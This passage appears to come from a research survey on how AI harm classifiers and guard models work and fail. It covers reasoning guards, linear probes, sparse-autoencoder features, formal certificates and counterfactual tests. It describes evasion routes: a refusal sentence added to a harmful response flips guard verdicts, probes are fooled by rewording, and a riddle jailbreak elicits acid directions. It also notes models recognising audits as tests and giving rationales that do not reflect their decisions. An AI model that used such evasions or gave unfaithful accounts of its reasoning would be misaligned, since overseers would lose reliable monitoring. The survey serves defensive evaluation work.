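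A month later, Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, extended the work to images. ResponseGuard, a guard with 2 billion parameters, reads the request, the response and any image in one pass and represents them as a list of numbers h. It compares h with six learned reference lists, two for safe content and four for harmful content. For each group of K references it computes

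z = log[ (1/K) Σ exp(cos(h, r) / 0.2) ]

where r is a reference and cos(h, r) measures how closely h and r point in the same direction. The probability of harm is σ(z for harmful − z for safe). The closest references dominate each sum, so a response can count as harmful by resembling just one kind of harm.

Na trained ResponseGuard on the training data for GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard for text and images, but removed the reasoning from the data. On responses, ResponseGuard averaged 77.3 and GuardReasoner-VL 76.6. On prompts, GuardReasoner-VL scored higher, 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because it did better on images. Na acknowledges that this is not a controlled test of reasoning, since the two guards are built on different models and trained with different objectives.

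ResponseGuard takes 68 milliseconds per verdict, while GuardReasoner-VL writes about 238 tokens and takes 10 seconds. ResponseGuard is therefore fast enough to recheck an answer after every sentence. Used this way, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

A guard can evidently match the accuracy of reasoning guards on most of these tests without writing out any reasoning. This doesn't show what the reasoning does in guards that do write it out, and they may still use it to reach their verdicts.

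### What stable verdicts show

Na thinks the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the guard has already reached. In the LeanGuard paper's model, the guard's first verdict y₀ is the label it would give from the input x alone. The guard then writes reasoning r to suit y₀ and computes its final verdict from x and r together. If the final verdict matches the first with probability at least 1 − ε, the reasoning can correct a wrong first verdict on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

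Na adds that the reasoning can't contain new information about the right answer, because the guard generates it from the input. The reasoning could still make the answer easier to compute, as writing out the steps does in arithmetic, so the argument depends on how small ε is.

Na estimates ε by rerunning the reasoning. In the LeanGuard study, the majority verdict over several runs differed from the original on 5.08% of inputs. For the ResponseGuard study, Na had GuardReasoner-VL reason about each input five times and compared the verdicts in pairs. Pairs of runs disagreed on 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of inputs with images. Longer reasoning was no more accurate than shorter reasoning.

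A low average rate of disagreement between runs could hide some texts whose verdicts vary a lot. If the verdict were a coin toss on 5% of texts and fixed on all the others, two runs would disagree 2.5% of the time. People are also most likely to want a reason when a text is borderline.

More seriously, rerunning the reasoning doesn't measure ε, because it compares one reasoned verdict with another, whereas ε concerns the verdict the guard would have given without reasoning. Suppose an answer about cleaning a bathroom warns the user never to mix bleach with ammonia. Without reasoning, a guard might label it harmful because of the two chemicals, but each time it reasons it might take the warning into account and pass the answer. The verdict would be the same in every run, as it should be if the reasoning is good, even though the reasoning had reversed the guard's first verdict every time.

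Na also trained a probe on the reasoning guard's activations at the point of the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The average estimated probability of harm was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. This is consistent with an early verdict, but the average could also stay flat if the estimates rose for some texts and fell for others.

Other experiments could separate the two readings better:

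| Experiment | If the reasoning produces the verdict | If the reasoning defends an earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reasoning again | Verdict rarely changes on clear cases | Verdict rarely changes |
| Ask for a verdict with no reasoning | Verdict changes on some texts | Verdict stays the same |
| Replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict | Verdict changes, or the guard points out the error | Verdict stays the same with no explanation, or copies the inserted conclusion |
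| Change one step and leave out the conclusion | Later steps and the verdict change to match | Verdict stays the same |

A changed verdict in the replacement experiment would not prove that the guard's own reasons matter. In Na's model the final label depends partly on r, so the guard might copy the conclusion of any reasoning it is given, even if it normally writes its reasoning to suit its first verdict. Changing a single step is a better test. For the cleaning answer, a researcher could edit the reasoning to deny that there is any warning, remove the conclusion, and let the guard continue.

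### Replacing the reasoning

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran the replacement experiment on 12 openly available reasoning models, none of them a guard. They used 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, computer code and legal decisions. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as though that model had written it, and let the model continue. They counted only cases in which the argument opposed the model's original reasoning.

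Let o be the model's normal output and o′ its output after the insertion. The model's reasoning on that problem counts as faithful if

χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1

The first two conditions require consistency, measured by χ, which is 1 if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or if the output gives a specific reason for changing its conclusion. The last condition requires causal influence, measured by κ, which is 1 if the insertion changes the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

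By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Usually the inserted argument had some effect, but the output was inconsistent afterwards. For example, the flawed argument might support one answer, and the model might then give a different one without explaining why.

The definition seems too strict in one respect. A model that points out the inserted error and returns to its original answer has κ = 0, so it counts as unfaithful, even though a careful reasoner should do the same. Such cases probably don't account for most of the 49.7%, because inconsistency caused more failures than a lack of causal influence did.

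The test included the two models that gpt-oss-safeguard was built from. The smaller model's outputs were faithful in 32.1% of cases and the larger model's in 27.5%, both among the three lowest scores. They did better on legal decisions, the task most like applying a policy, with 59.1% and 39.6%. OpenAI has since fine-tuned both models for a different task, so gpt-oss-safeguard may score differently, but these figures are a reason to test it.

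Training seems to affect faithfulness more than model size does. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another. Han and colleagues suggest this is because the usual rewards depend on the format and the final answer, and don't require the reasoning to support that answer. GuardReasoner's preference training also selects outputs by their final labels, so it could have a similar effect, though RFEval didn't test it.

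*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) comes closest to a replacement experiment on a guard. This guard reasons in internal activations instead of words, and the researchers replaced those activations with ones from another text. When the other text had the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the correct verdict, so the hidden reasoning influences the verdict. But when the other text had the same label, the guard became more confident on average. Reasons about a different text should not support a verdict on this one, so the activations may have carried over little more than the label.

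A written reason can also mention a factor that made no difference. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) studied general models making decisions with safety consequences. When the researchers raised a probability in the scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. A factor can have some influence without changing a decision, but a reader who assumed the increase was decisive whenever it was mentioned would usually have been wrong.

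### Where reasoning seems to help

Na suggests that the standard tests may be too easy for reasoning to make a difference, and expects it to help when a policy has several steps or rules that interact. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), at NVIDIA, had already found some evidence of this in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix with and without reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote, again given the correct labels. The table gives average F1 scores.

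| Guard | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, full dataset | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Reasoning, full dataset | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| One-sentence reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained both ways, run without reasoning | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained both ways, run with reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |

The custom policies included bans on financial and tax advice, and exceptions to the usual rules, such as for slurs in a game. Reasoning helped most when a policy could contradict what the guard had learned in training. It raised the score from 81.8 to 88.2 on the test set with such policies, but only from 87.1 to 87.6 on the other custom test set.

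Sreedhar and colleagues also conclude that reasoning guards need fewer training examples, since 5,000 worked as well as the full dataset and 500 gave a score of 82.8 on the standard tests. This is plausible, because an example with reasoning gives the guard much more text to learn from than a bare label. But the label-only guard in the comparison trained on the full dataset, so the figures don't show how well it would have done with 5,000 examples. And LeanGuard, which learns only from labels, reached 81.4 with a quarter of its data.

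The last two rows are the most useful for deciding whether reasoning produces the verdict, because they describe the same guard with the same weights. Leaving out the reasoning made no difference to the F1 score on the standard tests but lowered it by 1.3 points on the custom policies. The written reasoning therefore seems to contribute something to the verdicts when the rules are unfamiliar and little when they are familiar. Comparing individual verdicts would give stronger evidence, since two sets of verdicts can differ on many texts and still have the same F1 score.

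Training a guard on reasoning appears to help even when it is run without writing any. The guard trained on both reasoning and labels scored 84.7 on the standard tests when run this way, compared with 83.2 for the one trained only on labels. Writing full reasoning added about 171% to the time per text, and writing a single sentence added 35%. An operator could therefore leave reasoning off for familiar rules and turn it on for new ones.

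Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object to training guards on reasoning that defends a label chosen in advance. Their guard, ARBITER, reads only prompts. It writes the strongest case that the prompt is safe and the strongest case that it is unsafe, then compares them and decides which is stronger. It then gives a label and, for unsafe prompts, lists the phrases it treats as evidence. Llama 3.1 8B wrote both cases and the comparison in the training examples without access to the correct label.

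The correct label determines the winner in each training example, even if the guard's comparison supports the wrong side. Such an example would train the guard to name a winner that contradicts its own comparison. Islam and colleagues try to prevent this with a training term that pulls the internal representation of the comparison towards that of the correct case.

ARBITER's training also averages the error separately within the arguments, the winner, the label, the evidence and the formatting, then takes a weighted sum of these averages. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so 300 tokens of argument would count 300 times as much as a one-token label.

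After training on AEGIS2.0, ARBITER scored 87.1 on new prompts from that dataset, against 83.9 for a version trained in the ordinary way without reasoning. On two unfamiliar datasets, it scored 84.4 against 82.8 and 71.9 against 71.5. But the change in weighting might explain all of these gains. Under ordinary training, arguing both sides gave a lower F1 score than no reasoning in eight of nine comparisons, and the reported comparisons don't include a guard with the new weighting and no reasoning.

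Arguing both sides could still help a reviewer, whether or not it improves accuracy. If a guard flagged the answer about bleach and ammonia, a one-sided rationale might mention the toxic gas and omit the warning. A guard that also had to argue for "safe" would probably mention the warning, and the reviewer could then find it in the answer and overturn the flag.

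## What probes and internal features show

A linear probe writes no reasons, but anyone with access to the protected model can check the arithmetic behind its score. At each token it computes

score = w · h + b

where h stands for the activations, w for the learned weights and b for the learned constant. A score above zero corresponds to a probability of harm above one half. Each activation's share of the score is its value times its weight, and these shares plus b add up to the score exactly.

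The full list of shares is too long to use. For the 27-billion-parameter model in Cunningham and colleagues' example, it would have 188,416 unnamed entries at every token. Reading fewer layers would shorten the list, but in their tests it also let more attacks through.

### Where the score rises

The probe scores every token, and the developer has to combine these scores into a verdict. Cunningham and colleagues use a 16-token average in training. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so the one high score isn't enough to indicate harm. If all sixteen tokens score 1, the average is 1, which points to harm.

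Their training labels apply to whole exchanges, which causes a problem. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and then only one goes on to give a recipe for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm towards 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, since half the examples containing it have the label "harmful". To avoid this, they multiply the error at each token by

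u(t) = exp(s(t)) / Σ exp(s(t′))

where s(t) is the averaged score at token t and the sum runs over every position in the exchange. A position with a score of −3 gets about 1/400 of the weight of one with a score of 3. The probe can therefore treat the shared paragraph as harmless at almost no cost, provided that its score rises somewhere in the harmful answer. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalizes it heavily.

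A probe trained this way can score three paragraphs low and the fourth high, which helps a reviewer find the paragraph to read in a long answer. The location is only approximate, because averaging delays the rise by several tokens and the activations at each token also reflect all the text before it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack in which the user poses a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model answers in the same terms with directions for hydrochloric acid. If a probe's score rose at "combine them slowly", much of the cause would be in the prompt, where the clues identify the ingredients.

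Their tests didn't check the location either. An attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even after the harmful part of the answer.

Other ways of pooling preserve more or less of the location. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared three on prompts about biological weapons. The simplest averages the activations over the whole prompt, which loses the location and can drown a short dangerous passage in a long harmless text. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. A moving average did better. It updates a running value m from the probability p at each token,

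m(t) = 0.5 × p(t) + 0.5 × m(t − 1)

and uses the highest value of m as the final score. The latest token counts for half of m, so the peak comes close to the tokens that raised it. The third probe did about as well as the moving average. It adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations only at the last token. Its score has no location at all.

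Even if a reviewer knew exactly which part of an output raised a probe's score, they would not know why it did. If the score peaks on a sentence about growing bacteria, the probe might be responding to the species, the laboratory vocabulary, or the sentence's phrasing as a command. The reviewer may find a good reason for the flag in that sentence without learning which of these the probe responded to.

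### Splitting the score into features and a remainder

To name what a probe responds to, researchers need units that are easier to describe than single activations have usually seemed to be. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from a long learned list. Its first half computes how active each feature is, and nearly all of these values are zero. Its second half rebuilds the activations:

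ĥ = c + Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activity of feature j, dⱼ is a fixed list of numbers that represents the feature, and c is a constant list. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to the real activations h while keeping few features active. The match is never perfect, so there is a remainder e = h − ĥ. Replacing h with ĥ + e in the probe's formula gives

w · h + b = (b + w · c) + Σ zⱼ (w · dⱼ) + w · e

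The first term is the same for every text. Each feature contributes its activity multiplied by w · dⱼ, which measures how strongly the probe weights that feature. The last term is the part of the score that the features don't explain. Because the score is a sum of these terms, scores averaged over 16 tokens can be split the same way.

Take an invented output with a score of 3.0, a threshold of 2.5 and a first term of zero.

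| Part of the score | Activity | Probe's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature named "growing microorganisms" | 4.0 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Feature named "laboratory equipment" | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

The operator can truthfully say that two named features account for 70% of the score. But those features add up to only 2.1, and the output would have passed without the unexplained 0.9. That 0.9 could also be the sum of much larger amounts that partly cancel, such as +2.9 and −2.0.

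The equation also holds for any features, even if every dⱼ is replaced with random numbers, because the remainder makes up the difference. So the fact that the parts add up to 3.0 is not evidence that the features are meaningful or that their names fit.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and feature attribution can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives. For a harm probe, researchers could run the same naming procedure on an untrained model and see whether the names look any worse.

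### How well the names fit

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a collection of named safety features by training sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They found 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence or terrorism.

To find candidate features, the researchers wrote pairs of texts that were as similar as possible except that only one contained the concept, and kept features that were active mainly on that one. A language model then read texts that activated each feature to different degrees and wrote a description of the feature. To test the description, a model used it to predict where the feature would be active in other texts, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the predictions and the feature's actual activity.

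When the best of three models wrote the descriptions, the average correlation was 0.33, so the predictions accounted for about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity. Weng and colleagues consider a description usable if its correlation is above 0.2, and 80% of the descriptions met that threshold. Such descriptions may be good enough for browsing the features, but they are a weak basis for telling a user that the output was flagged because it describes growing microorganisms.

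The results also suggest a trade-off between the size of the remainder and how many features can be named. The table covers autoencoders trained at the same place in the model, each with a different number of features active at once.

| Features active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety features found | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
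| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | – |

With 2,000 active features, the unexplained remainder almost disappears, but so do the safety features. An operator who wants named features has to accept a fairly large remainder, and its size doesn't show how much of a probe's score comes from it.

The named features can also fail to explain an obvious case. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites and found three features that were generally active when it described a site as adult. One seemed to respond to the meaning of the web address and the other two to its form. All three were barely active for onlyfans.com, even though the model was confident that the site was adult. The model must have used something else, possibly features nobody had identified.

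Features may be more useful for investigating harm that a model fails to recognize. In another case study, an English request about child sexual abuse activated relevant features, and the model refused. When the request was in Hindi, those features were weak or absent, and the model didn't refuse. Weng and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, although in early experiments changing a few of the features altered the model's behaviour in the expected direction.

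### Named features against plain probes

If a few features captured what makes a prompt harmful, a probe using only those features should work about as well as one using every activation. It might even do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to pick up shortcuts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected this, but they reported in 2025 that the probe limited to a few features did worse.

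Their probes took only the prompt as input and were trained to detect harmful intent. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. The researchers wrapped some harmful prompts in role-play and other disguises. They also turned some dangerous-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the dangerous text contained. The final test used other collections, with disguises and harmless tasks absent from the training data.

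The plain probe scored 0.999 on this test, where the score is the chance that a random harmful prompt is rated higher than a random harmless one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe restricted to the best single feature couldn't fit its training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new prompts.

They also trained a plain probe on the rebuilt activations ĥ, which leave out the remainder. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on the new prompts. The remainder therefore contains information about harm, which matters more for unfamiliar texts, so an operator in the invented example couldn't dismiss the 0.9 as noise.

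Smith and colleagues are unsure why the features did worse. The autoencoder may have failed to learn the right concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, as someone who thinks harm is shapeless would predict. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The features did help the researchers check the data. In an early version, one of the best features for detecting harm seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions and the HarmBench prompts were all instructions, so punctuation predicted the label. The researchers removed this and other format differences before the comparison, and doing so probably helped the plain probe too. This kind of check may not need an autoencoder, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

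### Reading single neurons

Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to untangle the activity of a model's neurons, became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the figures preliminary and says they depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

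Two studies in November supported parts of this view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy. The passages were compared with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. The description "chemistry" would be enough to tell a chemistry passage from a random one, but a harm classifier has to tell harmful chemistry passages from harmless ones.

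Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

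If these findings hold up, neurons could offer another way to split a probe's score. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activity and adds the result to a running total that passes through the layers. When a probe takes that total as input, the neuron's share of the score is its activity multiplied by w · d, where w is the probe's weights and d is the neuron's fixed list. The calculation is the same as for an autoencoder's features, but it needs no second model and has no reconstruction error. The rest of the score comes mainly from the model's attention components, which move information between tokens and would need a separate explanation.

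The resulting list might be very long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Other critics object to the broader claim. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

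For harm detection, the results for neurons so far resemble those for autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The trained classifiers seem to use something that these neurons leave out, which could be a more accurate representation of harm or shortcuts in the labelled data.

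### Probes that learned the form of a prompt

There is good evidence that shortcuts can account for much of a probe's accuracy. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven language models at the last token of a prompt. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the training collections, but it often collapsed on prompts from other collections. The table gives four examples, all from classifiers trained with Alpaca as the harmless class.

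| Model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

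HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so an accuracy of zero means the classifier labeled them all harmless. The threshold can't fully explain this failure, because the Gemma classifier flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench ones.

A classifier that does much worse than chance has probably learned a feature that predicts the wrong label. That feature could be whether a prompt is a question or an instruction. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca is mostly instructions. A classifier could separate the two fairly well by treating questions as harmful, and it would then label HarmBench's instructions harmless. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they did test whether form matters.

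A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences was between 84% and 100% accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't require understanding harm, although the probes may use something other than word counts.

A more direct experiment used GPT-4o to rewrite the harmful prompts with harmless content and the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless sentences, changing their form but keeping their meaning, most of the false positives disappeared. For Llama 3.1 8B and sentences based on AdvBench, accuracy was 99.5% on the original prompts, 20.6% on the harmless versions and 96.0% on the paraphrases.

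This is strong evidence that the form of a prompt affected the verdict, but the probes may have reacted partly to odd wording. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, which produced phrases such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Paraphrasing the harmful originals as well would be a useful control, because a probe that also classified those as harmless might be treating anything in GPT-4o's style as harmless.

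Alarming words also affected the probes' verdicts. The probes flagged 40–80% of the prompts in the harmless half of XSTest, which includes the question about killing a Python process.

### How much the training data explains

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. They tried other layers and two other kinds of classifier, and none solved the problem. But they trained every version on the same sort of data, with all the harmful prompts from one collection and all the harmless ones from another. Any difference in how the collections were written, such as the use of questions, sentence length or punctuation, therefore predicts the label. These clues are easier to learn than harm and give the right answer in training, so nothing in the training pushes the classifier to detect harm instead.

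When the researchers asked three of the language models whether each prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5–100% of prompts, depending on the model and the collection. So the models can use the relevant information when asked, although it may not be easy to read from the activations given to the probes.

The Google DeepMind result suggests that better training data can make a probe rely on harmfulness rather than surface cues. Smith and colleagues also took their prompts from HarmBench and Alpaca, but they removed differences in format and included harmless requests that quoted dangerous text. A probe that relied on question marks or alarming words would have done badly on their training set. The two teams used different models, layers and measures, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap between 0.999 and near-zero accuracy is large enough to make data the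 most likely explanation.

Anthropic's probes also learn from matched data. In the 2025 study of pooling, Claude models generated about 70,000 training prompts from one written constitution, half of them harmful and half harmless. The researchers then altered prompts with translations, ciphers and jailbreak templates, standard wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. Because both classes come from the same source, a probe can't use the source to tell them apart. On a test that included unfamiliar disguises and real attempts to break an earlier system, the two better probes performed between two separate classifiers that would add about 2% and 9% to the cost of running the protected model. However, the people who wrote those attempts were attacking other classifiers and couldn't adapt to the probes.

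Attackers who could adapt made about 198,000 attempts on the later production system over an estimated 1,736 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues report one serious gap. The second classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so it can't catch what the probe misses. If the probe had depended on the form of a prompt as heavily as the probes in *False Sense of Security* did, attackers should have found many ways past it, since rewording is one of the first things they try.

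That is good evidence about harmful texts that the system might miss, but users whose texts are flagged need evidence about harmless ones, and that evidence is less favourable. Cunningham and colleagues mention, without giving a figure, that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. Generating the harmful and harmless examples from one constitution removes differences of source, but harmful prompts about biological weapons will still contain more biology than a random harmless prompt. A probe could therefore have learned to ignore format and still rely too much on topic.

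### What a formal guarantee covers

Tests can cover only a sample of the texts a classifier might receive. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove something about all the texts in a region. They trained three classifiers of toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each ends with the same calculation as a linear probe, σ(w · h + b), and the proof concerns only this last step.

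They ran 10,000 texts labelled harmful through each classifier, recorded the final activations, and drew a box around them. The box gives every activation i a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value uᵢ, after a rotation that makes it fit more tightly. The lowest score anywhere in the box is then

b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

Each activation can vary inside the box without affecting the others, so the sum is smallest when every term is smallest. This happens when each activation is at the low end of its range if its weight is positive and at the high end if its weight is negative. Since σ never reverses the order of two scores, this point also has the lowest probability of harm. If it reaches the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

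Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and the bias b is zero. If the first ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, a probability of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every combination of activations in these ranges. If the second activation can go up to 3, the lowest score is −1, a probability of 0.27, so a flag is no longer guaranteed.

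All the boxes failed for all three classifiers, including smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. A box can fail because it contains combinations of activations that no text would produce. But Kezins and colleagues also found original texts that the classifiers scored as low as 0.002. A box that encloses a missed text can't pass, so these misses alone were enough to make the single large box fail. Running the classifiers on the texts would have revealed these misses without any proof.

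For a softer guarantee, the researchers replaced the box with overlapping bell curves fitted to the harmful activations and calculated how much of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts.

The certificate covers only how the classifier behaves inside the region, not whether harmless texts fall there too, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect certificate. The certificate also doesn't identify an output feature. The region is a set of activations, and Kezins and colleagues say that its points can't be turned back into text, so a reviewer has nothing to look for in the output. The proof assumes that the region represents harm, an assumption that rests on the labels of the texts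 used to define the region.

If a box did pass, and a student's lecture handout produced activations inside it, the certificate would guarantee that the classifier flags the handout. The student already knows this, and the guarantee would hold even if the handout were harmless.

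## What verdicts depend on when one feature is changed

The student could learn more by removing one passage from the handout and resubmitting the rest. If the flag disappears, the classifier would not have flagged the handout without that passage. Researchers call this a counterfactual edit. They change one feature of a text, keep everything else the same, and compare the two verdicts. The method needs no access to the classifier's weights or activations, and unlike masking, it can leave a text that still reads normally.

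Interpreting the result requires knowing whether the edit should change the verdict. Removing the warning from the answer about bleach and ammonia could make a safe answer dangerous, so a good classifier should be sensitive to that change. Adding a polite opening line shouldn't change the verdict. If an edit changes the verdict but not the harm, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

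### Counting changed verdicts

A single edit tells us about a single verdict. To find out whether a classifier generally depends on a feature, researchers make the same edit to many texts and count the changes. For N harmful outputs,

flip rate = (1/N) Σ [ g(x) = harmful and g(T(x)) = harmless ]

where g(x) is the verdict on output x, T(x) is the edited output, and the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The choice of N matters. If a classifier catches 60 of 100 harmful outputs and an edit makes it miss 30 of those, the flip rate is 30% of all harmful outputs but 50% of the ones it had caught.

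As with masking, the result means little without a comparison. Here the comparison is with control edits, which change the text in the same place and in a similar way but leave the feature unchanged.

Even with good controls, it is hard to change only one feature, since making a sentence less formal may also make it shorter and vaguer. An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant, because the score may have fallen from 0.95 to 0.55 without crossing a threshold of 0.5. Researchers can also test only the features they think of.

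A language model may also detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable demographic difference, although the method picked up artificial differences they had planted. However, the models almost always identified the more transparent audits as tests, and the advantage a candidate gained from coming first was as large as any demographic effect in the study. The models were making decisions about people rather than classifying harm, but a reassuring result from an obvious test may still not carry over to ordinary use.

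### Refusal wording as a shortcut

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, give the most complete example of a counterfactual test on guard models that read a prompt and a response together. They began with the training data. Developers often get harmless responses to harmful prompts from a safety-trained model, which tends to refuse, and harmful responses from a model without that training. In WildGuardMix, the responses to harmful prompts have these labels:

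| | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Response refuses | 10,651 | 0 |
| Response complies | 2,294 | 8,341 |

A classifier that labelled every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would get 89% of these labels right. It would get 93% right on GuardReasoner's training data, where 114 of 19,750 refusals have the label "harmful". So a guard can do well in training by treating refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless. That is usually correct, but a response can refuse in one sentence and give dangerous instructions in the next.

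To test whether guards had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses from WildGuardMix's test set and added a short refusal to each, without changing the prompt or the original response. They tried three refusals and counted a response as flipped if any of them changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. As controls, they added three other short sentences in the same place: an offer of the information, a remark that the topic involved safety, and an unrelated fact. The table gives flip rates as a share of all the harmful responses.

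| Guard | Refusal wording | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

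WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, was the most affected. It had originally caught only 67% of the harmful responses, and refusal wording undid about 56% of those correct flags. Given the controls, adding an arbitrary sentence or mention of safety would probably not have had the same effect. WildGuard also seems to respond to the meaning of a refusal and not just to a keyword. A fragment that shared words with a refusal but didn't express one changed no verdicts, and fuller refusals changed more verdicts than partial ones.

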